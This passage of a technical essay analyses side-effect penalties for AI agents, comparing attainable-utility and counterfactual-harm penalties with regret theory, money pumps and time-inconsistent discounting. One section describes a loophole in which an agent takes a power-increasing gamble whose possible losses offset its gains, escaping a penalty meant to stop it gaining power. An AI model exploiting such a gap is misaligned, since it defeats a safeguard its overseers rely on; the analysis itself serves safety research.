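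Turner's answer depends on what the penalty is for. His priority is to stop a very capable AI from gaining power on a catastrophic scale, and he thinks that if a penalty can do this cleanly, it will not need to distinguish pigeons from cats. For everyday side effects, he expects a penalty to work fairly well without such distinctions, but not perfectly. For example, an attainable-utility penalty would miss a vase that the agent breaks on the other side of the planet, because the loss would not change what the agent itself can achieve.

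## Is it coherent to judge an outcome by what would have happened otherwise?

With a no-op baseline, the value of an outcome depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For example, the penalty for a broken vase depends on whether a cat would have broken it anyway. The earlier case of the two rooms showed that no utility function over action-outcome pairs can represent this dependence. Statisticians and economists still dispute whether such preferences can be coherent over some richer set of objects, mostly in the context of medicine and gambling.

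### Regret about the option not taken

Economists have long studied preferences of this kind. In regret theory, which David Bell and the team of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, people care about the money they receive and about what another choice would have paid. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give Bell's version of the utility as

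y + 1 − e^(−k(y − y′))

Here y is the amount received, y′ is the amount the other option would have paid, and k > 0 sets the strength of regret. Receiving more than the other option would have paid adds at most 1 to the utility, but receiving less subtracts an amount that grows exponentially with the shortfall.

Bell's formula can explain choices that expected utility over money cannot. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the independence axiom requires the same choice in each. With k = 0.003 and unrelated lotteries, Bell's formula yields both popular choices. It favors the sure $3,000 in the first pair because someone who gambles has a 20% chance of getting nothing after turning that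 money down. It favors the chance of $4,000 in the second pair because either choice will probably pay nothing, and missing $4,000 hurts more than missing $3,000.

Regret theory compares an outcome with what the rejected option would have produced. A side-effect penalty has the same structure, but its baseline is the no-op, in which the agent does nothing.

### Penalties for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, built this kind of comparison into an objective for AI systems that make decisions for people. They compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment:

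V = U − λ·h, where h is the expected value of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

U is the utility to the person affected. The harm h counts only cases where that person would have been better off under the default, and λ sets how much extra weight harm gets.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, and treatment 1's is 0. If survival is worth 1, V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

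Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Harm and benefit have equal weight in ordinary expected utility, but an agent that maximizes V requires 1 + λ units of benefit to accept each unit of harm.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An agent that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. An agent that subtracts a multiple of the variance never makes the clever trade, and may cancel the investment, because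 it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse agent either multiplies the investment or makes the trade, depending on its degree of harm aversion, λ, and never lowers Alice's expected return.

Richens and colleagues prove that an objective that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome cannot, in general, produce the same behaviour as one that also considers what would have happened otherwise. Under mild conditions, for any objective of the first kind, some change in the outcome probabilities makes the agent needlessly harmful, meaning that another action would have had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent on the same objective in the changed environment does not help. A harm penalty can preserve most of the benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, lowering the dose from the one with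 the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar penalty at every step of a decision process. The agent's reward is Y − β·HR, where Y is the outcome and β is the penalty weight. The harm rate, HR, is the probability, given the current state, that a reference action would have led to a better outcome. In their example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 18 + 12 = 30 across the four patients and an average harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives 18 + 11 = 29 and an average harm rate of 1/4. Without discounting, the two plans are worth 7.5 − β and 7.25 − β/2 per patient, so the second is better if β is above 0.5.

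### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue in *Russian roulette* that such preferences can give absurd advice. In their example, a person has to play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber gun, which is the status quo, or a seven-chamber gun. Each gun has one bullet. Following the principle "first, do no harm", switching to the seven-chamber gun scores +0.5 if it saves the person's life and −1 if it kills them.

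| What would happen | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|
| The person survives with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| The person dies with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |
| Only the seven-chamber gun spares them | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Only the six-chamber gun spares them | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21. Because this is negative, the rule favors keeping the six-chamber gun, although switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. The harm penalty of Richens and colleagues leads to the same choice for any λ above 1/5, because V is then less than 35/42 for the seven-chamber gun and equal to 35/42 for the default.

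The result depends on the assumption that the two spins are independent. Let h be the probability that only the six-chamber gun would spare the person. Switching raises the chance of survival by 1/42 overall, so the probability that it saves the person is h + 1/42, and the expected score is

0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2

If the two guns' outcomes are independent, h is 5/42 and the score is −1/21. If the seven-chamber gun kills only when the other gun would have killed too, h is 0 and the score is 1/84. No experiment could measure h, because nobody can take the same turn with both guns.

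Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each outcome as random for the individual and comparing the survival probabilities before applying the asymmetric score. This gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which favours switching. They would keep the original method if an antidote for a deadly snakebite failed in the sixth of the population with one genetic condition, and a new antidote failed in the seventh with another, unrelated condition. Switching would then kill particular people, already determined by their genes, and someone might reasonably refuse to do it. The choice of method is less clear when outcomes are fixed in advance but arbitrary, as when a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six and could instead lose those with numbers divisible by seven. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random.

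Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a sensible choice. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest before trial if a judge released them without bail, and 6/7 would if the judge set cash bail. A judge who thinks it worse to cause a crime through coercion than to fail to prevent one may prefer release. An ordinary utility function can also lead to an absurd choice in Russian roulette, for instance if it heavily penalizes switching guns. On this view, the mistake is choosing the wrong utility for the situation.

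They also find that the proposed repair, comparing the probabilities first, is incomplete because the result depends on how the score is written. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if the person survives with the six-chamber and seven-chamber gun respectively, and 0 otherwise. A designer can write the score as two rules, half a point for a rescue and minus one for a death, or as the formula 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). The two versions always agree when y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. If survival probabilities replace these values, the rules favour the seven-chamber gun, but the formula again gives −1/21.

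### Preferences that go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem that arises with more than two options. They imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death within a year (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), 5/6 |
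| Strong antibiotics | Disease resistant to strong antibiotics (2), 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Disease resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

A doctor switches to a new treatment if it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics are worse than doing nothing only for patients who would get outcome 2 with them and outcome 4 without them. At most half of patients get outcome 2, so strong antibiotics help at least half. By a similar argument, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half of patients. But doing nothing is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds of patients, so following the rule twice leads the doctor to a treatment that harms most of them.

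Sawant and Stensrud say the cycle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. They recommend comparing expected utilities instead. One scale that respects the order of the six outcomes gives expected utilities of 25/6 for no treatment, 36/6 for strong antibiotics and 30/6 for weak ones, and another scale reverses the ranking. Someone therefore has to choose a scale, but the treatments won't form a cycle whichever one they choose.

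This example is less damaging to the two harm penalties above than to the doctor's rule. With the current treatment as the default, an agent that maximizes U − λh switches only if the gain in expected utility is more than λ times the harm. Expected utility therefore rises with every switch, so no series of switches can lead back to the starting treatment. The same is true of a single choice under Y − β·HR, with expected outcome in place of expected utility. The agent may still favor its starting treatment too strongly.

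Koch and colleagues give a simpler cycle, which also works for vases. Suppose three routes across a room leave the following numbers of vases standing, each with probability 1/3:

- Route A: 2, 4 or 9
- Route B: 1, 6 or 8
- Route C: 3, 5 or 7

Each route leaves five vases standing on average. An agent compares two routes at a time and prefers the one more likely to leave more vases standing. If the results are independent, each comparison has nine equally likely pairs of results.

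| Comparison | Pairs in which the first route does better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 over 1; 4 over 1; 9 over 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6 over 3 and 5; 8 over 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
| C against A | 3 over 2; 5 over 2 and 4; 7 over 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it considered each offer separately, it would pay to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A, like the professor with three contracts.

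### A utility function over potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues answer both objections by changing the objects of preference. Each object is an action together with the potential outcome of each available action. One such object in the roulette case is "uses the seven-chamber gun, would have died with the six-chamber gun, survives with the seven-chamber gun".

Their theorem applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to lotteries over these objects. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some function ũ(d; y₀, y₁, …) of the action d and the potential outcomes y₀, y₁, and so on. The proof requires nothing new, because the original theorem does not depend on what the objects are. The harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues and the roulette score are both functions of this kind.

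In the route example, "A, when B was the alternative" and "A, when C was the alternative" are now different objects. The three winning choices tie at 5/9 and the three losing choices tie at 4/9, so the cycle disappears.

Two further axioms mark out simpler kinds of utility function. Both concern lotteries in which the action is the same and certain.

- Irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes: the agent is indifferent between two such lotteries if the outcome of the chosen action has the same probabilities in both. With the first four axioms, this gives an ordinary utility over action-outcome pairs, u(d; y_d).
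- Irrelevance of counterfactual correlation: the agent is indifferent if each potential outcome, taken separately, has the same probabilities in both. With the first four axioms, this gives a sum with one term per potential outcome, u₀(d; y₀) + u₁(d; y₁) + …

The second axiom is additive independence, with the potential outcomes as the attributes. An agent that satisfies it may care whether the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, but it can't care how often the robot breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. A harm penalty counts exactly those cases, so it generally violates both axioms.

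### What data can and cannot reveal

The additive form matters in practice because nobody observes two potential outcomes for the same case. An experiment can show that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive, but not how many of those who die under treatment would have lived without it. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) proves that data from a suitable experiment determine the expected value of a counterfactual objective if and only if the objective is additive in the potential outcomes. Each term of an additive objective depends on the outcome of only one action, so data on that action are enough to determine the term's average.

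With two actions, however, an additive objective leads to the same choices as an ordinary one. Suppose the actions lead to outcomes y₀ and y₁, and the utility is f(outcome of the chosen action) + g(outcome of the other action). Subtracting g(y₀) + g(y₁) lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The remaining value is f − g, which depends only on the chosen action's outcome.

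With three actions, this subtraction may not work. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. The judge may regret supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released, and regret detaining that person more. Both regrets depend on what the person would have done if released. A single subtraction would remove both if that fact had the same weight for supervision and detention, but it can't here because the weights differ.

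Researchers who still want a harm penalty must assume how the potential outcomes are related. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between an action's outcome and the reference action's outcome, and acknowledge that data cannot determine it. In their version with normally distributed outcomes, suppose an action does better than the reference action by 1 on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ = 0, 16% if ρ = 0.5, and about 1% if ρ = 0.9. With β = 5, the penalty would be 1.2 if ρ = 0, which is more than the average gain, but less than 0.1 if ρ = 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ to see whether the conclusions change.

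Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened otherwise. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek disputes the view that there is a specific number of heads that would have come up if someone had tossed a coin 1,000 times. If no such fact exists for an untossed coin, it is hard to say whether the other gun would have killed the player. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) drops the assumption that hidden variables determine every outcome, but still assigns probabilities to counterfactuals. Like Gelman and Mikhaeil, it treats the outcomes of the two guns as independent, so its answer to the roulette calculation is −1/21, which Gelman and Mikhaeil found unacceptable.

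### Comparing every action with the same baseline

Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways to turn preferences over potential outcomes back into a ranking of ordinary options. In the menu-dependent reading, the agent compares an option only with the others currently on offer, which is how the three routes produced a cycle. If the same symmetrical rule applies to every pair of options, a utility excludes cycles for all lotteries, however they are correlated, only if it has the form u(outcome of the chosen option) + h(both outcomes), where h is the same whichever option the agent chooses. Since h then never affects the choice, the agent behaves as if it had ordinary preferences.

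In the context-dependent reading, the agent evaluates every option against one fixed list, which may include options not currently on offer. Each option has a single value, so the agent's preferences cannot form a cycle. The ranking can still depend on what else is on the list. In one example, the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B if a third lottery, which it cannot choose, pays out a quarter of the time, but prefers B to A if the third lottery pays out three-quarters of the time.

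A no-op baseline works like a fixed list because, in a given state, R(s, a) − λ·d assigns one number to each action regardless of how many other actions are available at that step. The agent's preferences among actions therefore cannot form a cycle, but the choice of baseline can still reverse those preferences. Suppose the designer treats one of the three routes from the earlier example as the default. Let the value of a route be the average number of vases left standing, minus 9 times the probability that the default would have left more.

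| Default | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Route B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Route C | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but C ranks above B when the default is A, even though A itself has not changed and the agent is not choosing it. The default always comes first here because the three averages are equal and only the default has no penalty. A designer who replaces the no-op with a safer default, as some researchers propose for driving, therefore also changes how the agent ranks all its other actions.

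### A coin toss with no penalty

A fixed baseline rules out cycles, but independence can still fail. Koch and colleagues show that if an agent applies a nonlinear rule to average outcomes, its preferences may violate that axiom even over potential outcomes. Their example gives half a point whenever an action raises the probability of survival, by however little. (Gelman and Mikhaeil's own score grows with the difference in probabilities. Used alone, it ranks switches in the same order as the difference itself, so it escapes this counterexample.)

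Koch and colleagues do not discuss side-effect penalties, but the same reasoning extends to attainable utility. The penalty is the absolute difference between two Q-values, |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|. Each Q-value is already an average over possible outcomes. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that there is one auxiliary reward and that doing nothing gives an attainable utility of 10 for certain. Three levers complete the task equally well.

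| Lever | Attainable utility afterwards | Q-value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 14 or 6, with equal chances | 10 | 0 |

The agent is indifferent between the first lever and the second, so by the independence axiom it should be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between their results. The third lever is that coin toss, and the agent strictly prefers it. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent would give up up to 4λ of task reward to get the coin toss instead of either certain result. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on probabilities failed in the same way with the hall lamp.

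The problem arises even with a single lever, so it can't be avoided by replying that pulling the third lever is a different action whose value need not be an average of the other two. Suppose that the lever raises attainable utility to 14 in one room and lowers it to 6 in another, while doing nothing gives 10 in both. If the agent knows which room it is in, the penalty for pulling the lever is 4. If it thinks the rooms are equally likely, the penalty is 0. The action and the potential outcomes are the same whether or not the agent knows the room, so no utility function over them can produce both penalties. The agent would even give up some reward to avoid finding out which room it was in.

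This loophole matters because the penalty is meant to stop an agent from gaining power. An agent could, with little penalty, take a gamble that greatly increases its abilities if it succeeds, provided that failing would reduce them by about as much. Using several auxiliary rewards makes this harder, because the gains and losses must balance for each one. But the penalty for a gamble is never more than the average penalty for its results, and it can be less.

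The agent still violates independence if only losses are penalized. The penalties are then 0 for the first lever, 4 for the second and 0 for the third, which gives an even chance of either of the first two levers' results. Because the agent prefers the first lever to the second, independence requires it to prefer the first to the third, but it is indifferent between them.

The designer could instead take the absolute value for each possible outcome and then average. The third lever changes attainable utility by 4 whether it goes up or down, so all three penalties are 4 and independence holds. The designer then needs the probabilities of the lever's possible results, not just their average, and those are enough as long as the no-op's result is certain. But suppose the no-op also leads to 14 or 6 with equal chances. If its result always matches the third lever's, the penalty is 0. If the two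 results are independent, the penalty is 4, because half the time they differ by 8. If they are always opposite, the penalty is 8. Both actions have the same probabilities and a Q-value of 10 in every case, so the designer can't work out the penalty from the probabilities or the Q-values. A programmer with a simulator can replay the same random numbers after both actions, but the penalty then depends on how the simulator uses those numbers.

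A linear penalty, Q(s, no-op) − Q(s, a), avoids both difficulties. It treats a gamble as the average of its results, and it requires only the two Q-values. However, it rewards the agent for gaining abilities, which attainable utility preservation should prevent. The first lever's penalty, for example, is −4. Reversing the sign would reward the agent for losing abilities instead. The baseline also stops mattering, because Q(s, no-op) is the same for every action in the state and cancels when actions are compared.

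| Penalty | First lever | Second lever | Third lever | Satisfies independence | Requires only averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in the average | 4 | 4 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Average of the absolute changes | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Linear | −4 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

### Do finer descriptions make the axioms empty?

Koch and colleagues removed the cycle among the three routes by describing the options more finely, as the professor with three contracts could also do. John Broome has warned that the axioms would rule nothing out if such distinctions were unlimited. Rohin Shah has made a similar point about AI systems. Whatever an agent does, it maximizes some utility function over whole histories of the world, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it actually does and 0 to all others. If so, calling a side-effect penalty coherent means little.

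The objection is right that the axioms exclude nothing if outcomes can be redescribed without limit. But the potential outcomes are a fixed set, and the axioms do exclude some penalties on that set. The attainable-utility penalty violates them, as the single-lever example showed, while a harm penalty that averages over individual cases satisfies them.

The penalty formula also excludes much of what the axioms allow. Shah's all-purpose utility function has no implications for a new room until someone has seen what the agent does there. By contrast, suppose an agent maximizes U − λh with the same λ and the same default everywhere. If it ranks an action with three units of expected benefit and one of expected harm above the default in one room, it must do the same for any such action in every other room, and a designer can check whether it does.

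Philosophers have also defended distinguishing outcomes by what would have happened otherwise. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, extended Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can value claims about what would have happened. They showed that an agent whose preferences depend on such claims can still be choosing the option it finds most desirable. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, argues that the value of a counterfactual cannot be reduced to the value of facts about what actually happens. *Counterfactual Desirability* goes further and finds that the extra conditions for ordinary expected utility imply "highly implausible epistemic principles". On this view, ignoring what would have happened is a substantive assumption that needs its own defence.

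Some of these distinctions may still be unreasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments* would treat two outcomes as different only if rationality permits a preference between them. In the snakebite case, a doctor can reasonably care whether a patient would have lived with the old antidote, since that depended on the patient's genes. It is much harder to see why a roulette player should care whether the other gun would have fired on a spin that never took place. The theorem of Koch and colleagues covers both preferences equally. They accept this and leave the choice of utility function to the decision-makers.

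A finer description of outcomes also doesn't protect an agent from losing money. An agent that takes each offer as it comes and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will still pay three fees to end up where it started, even if its preferences over potential outcomes are transitive. In a single state, a fixed no-op baseline does protect the agent, because each action has one value and trades that each raise this value can't lead back to the starting point.

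Completeness raises another difficulty because it requires the agent to rank "breaks a vase that would have been safe" against "breaks a vase that the cat would have broken", but a robot never chooses whether there is a cat in the room. Koch and colleagues show that choices within one fixed situation determine the utility only up to an arbitrary function of the potential outcomes. For example, a penalty of 6 for breaking a safe vase leads to the same choices in that room as a reward of 6 for every action that leaves it whole. The two differ only when someone compares situations. Koch and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who can afford to run a policy in only one of two cities, and a robot's owner might similarly have to decide which of two rooms to send it to.

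## Do the agent's preferences stay consistent over time?

In a single state, a fixed no-op baseline gives each action one value, so the agent's preferences can't be circular. But an agent makes many choices in a row, and its preferences at one step may conflict with those at another. For example, it might plan to spare a vase and then break it. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, calls an agent time-inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier one, it would give up a positive amount of reward to restrict its choices at the later one. He warns that the environment could then extract reward from the agent, which would gain nothing in return.

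### From histories to a sum of rewards

If an agent's preferences over lotteries on whole histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). This utility can always be written as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the change in u at that step. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, requires a fifth axiom.

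Write t·A for "first the transition t, then a history drawn from the lottery A". The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, assigns each transition t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

If γ(t) = 1, both sides are coin tosses between the same two futures, and the agent does not mind which of the two has to wait until after t. In general, taking expected utilities and rearranging gives

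u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same transition first shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A). Applying this repeatedly to the rest of the history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃) and so on, which is the usual discounted return if γ is the same for every transition. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

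Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add conditions of increasing strength to the same four axioms.

| Added condition | Meaning | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past does not affect the ranking of what comes next from a given state | r(t) + m(t)·u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Additivity | Swapping one past for another in one branch of a lottery does not affect the ranking either | r(t) + u(h) |
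| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

The proof for memorylessness uses the same step as the proof of the earlier formula for actions and outcomes, G(a) + K(a)·V(o). If the agent ranks futures the same way with and without t in front, then u(t·h) must be a positive affine transformation of u(h), with constant r(t) and multiplier m(t). Bowling and colleagues' axiom amounts to memorylessness with the multiplier capped at 1.

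Preferences can be memoryless without being additive. Suppose breaking a vase has a utility of −6 and halves the value of everything the robot does afterwards, because the owner no longer trusts its work. A delivery normally worth 10 is then worth 5, so breaking the vase and then delivering has a utility of −1. The robot still prefers delivering to not delivering after breaking the vase, as memorylessness requires. But an even chance of doing both or neither has an expected utility of −0.5, while an even chance of only breaking the vase or only delivering has an expected utility of 2. If utilities simply added, both lotteries would have an expected utility of 2.

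This resembles additive independence, with the steps as attributes. But the earlier theorems do not carry over directly, because a robot cannot combine transitions freely. Each transition must start in the state where the last one ended. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this is why they needed stronger axioms.

Their plain sum has no discount factor, but they show that a chance of the episode ending at each step can take its place. A 1% chance corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99.

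Under path-obliviousness, a robot that breaks a vase and restores it perfectly is as good as one that never touched it. A penalty on the final state alone can meet this condition, but most of the penalties described earlier do not, because they also apply at the steps before the repair.

### Which penalties are Markov rewards?

Lindner and colleagues write the baseline as b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t), a function of the starting state, the previous state and the time. Each of the usual baselines depends on only some of these inputs.

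| Baseline | What it depends on | What the designer must add to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The starting state, unless it is always the same |
| Inaction since the start | s₀ and t | The time, and the starting state if it varies |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ₋₁ | Nothing, if rewards may depend on a whole transition |
| Inaction since the last task reward | The state at that reward and the time since | Both |

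Suppose a robot should leave a window as it found it, but its state records only the window's current position. The robot should prefer a future in which the window ends up open if it found the window open, and one in which the window ends up closed if it found it closed. No choice of γ(t) allows this, because the first transition can shrink the difference in value between two futures but cannot change its sign. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar example, in which the right second action depends on the first, to a violation of their fifth axiom. The violation disappears if the state also records whether the robot found the window open or closed.

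The inaction baseline has the same difficulty even if the robot always starts in the same place. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will reach the end and break at the fifth step, but the robot takes it off at the first. At the second step, the vase is whole on the floor, and it would also be whole if the robot had done nothing, so the deviation is 0. At the sixth step, the room looks the same, but the deviation is 1 because the vase would have broken by then. A robot that doesn't know which step it is on cannot predict this penalty.

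The designer can easily fix this inconsistency by adding a clock to the state, or a copy of the baseline state that moves forward by one no-op at every step. Storing the whole history would make any reward Markov, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways to specify an agent's objective and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

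Under the stepwise penalty, the agent can act optimally without remembering its history. Turner and colleagues point out that the attainable-utility penalty defines a new decision process with the same states, actions and transitions as the original but a different reward. This still holds with rollouts, because the designer computes them from the previous and present states.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that the attainable-utility penalty violates independence. In that case, the agent did not know which of two rooms it was in, so the penalty depended on the agent's beliefs. Within one known environment, each pair of a state and an action has a single penalty, and a lever with a random result is simply another action with its own penalty. The five axioms then hold for lotteries over histories.

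Bowling and colleagues define preferences without reference to the environment, which determines only which histories are possible and how likely they are. An attainable-utility penalty depends on the environment through its Q-values. If someone locks a door at the far end of the building, the Q-values change, and the penalty for a step the robot takes far from that door may change too. The same history can therefore receive different totals in two buildings.

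*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a related reason not to start from preferences over histories. People often consider what could have happened when they judge a history, so it is unclear that such preferences should satisfy independence. Pitis instead starts from preferences over prospects, each consisting of a state and a policy for acting from then on. This leaves room for counterfactual concerns, but only within one decision process.

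### Different discount factors for the task and the harm

In the formula R − λ·d, the penalty is subtracted from the task reward at each step, so the same discount factor applies to both. Krakovna and colleagues use a separate discount factor when calculating reachability, but it only affects the size of d. A designer may still want to discount the task reward and the penalty at different rates. For example, the recipient of a parcel may care mainly about getting it soon, while the owner of the room may care almost as much about a scratch next month as about one today.

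Suppose a shortcut gives the recipient a gain of 10, discounted at 0.9 per step, and causes the owner a harm of 4, discounted at 0.99. If the robot can take the shortcut now, the net value is 10 − 4 = 6. If the shortcut is ten steps away, the gain is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.49, and the harm 4 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 3.62. The net value is about −0.13, so the robot plans to avoid the shortcut. One step later, the net value is positive and the robot reverses its plan. At the start, the robot would have given up as much as 0.13 in value to have someone block the shortcut, which makes it time-inconsistent by Armstrong's definition.

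Pitis gives an example in which an agent reverses its plan every day. Each day the agent can work, for a reward of 0.3 discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day, or play, for a reward of 0.5 discounted by a factor of 0.5 per day. It values a plan by adding the discounted totals for work and play. The agent prefers to play today, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and to work from tomorrow on, because tomorrow's work is worth 0.27 today and tomorrow's play only 0.25. When tomorrow comes, the same calculation makes it prefer to play again, so it never works.

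| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of weights avoids this. When the objectives may have different discount factors, combined preferences that depend only on the present state cannot meet all of the theorem's conditions. These include the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the indifference half of Harsanyi's Pareto condition, and dynamic consistency, which requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to match tomorrow's ranking. The method must also work for any objectives that are individually consistent, and each objective must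 be able to affect the result.

The core of the proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the overall value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant. Suppose the first objective ranks two plans for tomorrow equally but the second does not, and let D be the difference between them in V₂ tomorrow.

- Tomorrow, the overall difference is w₂·D. The agent discounts this at its own overall factor γ, so today it is γ·w₂·D.
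- Today, the second objective discounts the difference at γ₂, so the weighted sum gives w₂·γ₂·D.

The two must be equal, so γ = γ₂. The same argument with the objectives swapped gives γ = γ₁, and both equations can't hold if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

The agent can stay consistent by letting the weights depend on its history. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step, which requires storing one extra number per objective. Only the ratio of the parcel's weight to the scratch's weight affects each choice, so this is the same as multiplying λ by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 at each step. After ten steps, the harm of 4 counts as 4 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 10.4, which outweighs the gain of 10, so the robot avoids the shortcut as it planned.

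Over many steps, however, this rule produces strange behaviour. After 50 steps λ has grown about 117-fold, so the robot refuses a gain of 10 to prevent a harm of 0.1. An identical robot switched on at that moment in the same room would accept any harm below 10 for the same gain. Staying consistent with the first plan thus paralyses the robot, just as a very large λ does.

Pitis acknowledges that under dynamic consistency, the preferences at the first step determine everything afterwards, and considers this a strong argument against relying on it over long periods. Two compromises deliberately give up some consistency. One resets the weights every N steps. The other, historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of earlier weights. In a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, the first day's planner can get at most 3.200, by playing once and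 then working forever. With slow fading, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step, and the first planner still gets 3.163.

An agent that foresees its own preference reversals can also plan around them. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter study discount functions that change with the agent's age and show that a rational policy exists even for an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent.

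The same issue arises when designers change λ during use. If the agent values each future step with the λ that will apply at that step, including the time in its state is enough to keep its preferences consistent. If it instead plans the whole future with today's λ but later acts on a different one, it can reverse its plans, as in the case with two discount factors.

### An agent that restricts itself

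Armstrong's 2020 argument concerns agents with a single discount factor, γ. In his example, a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. It gets a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is p, for the first time it stands on a red button. A robot n steps from the red button could get a discounted reward of p·γⁿ by walking there, so moving from n steps away to m steps away incurs an attainable-utility penalty of p·|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

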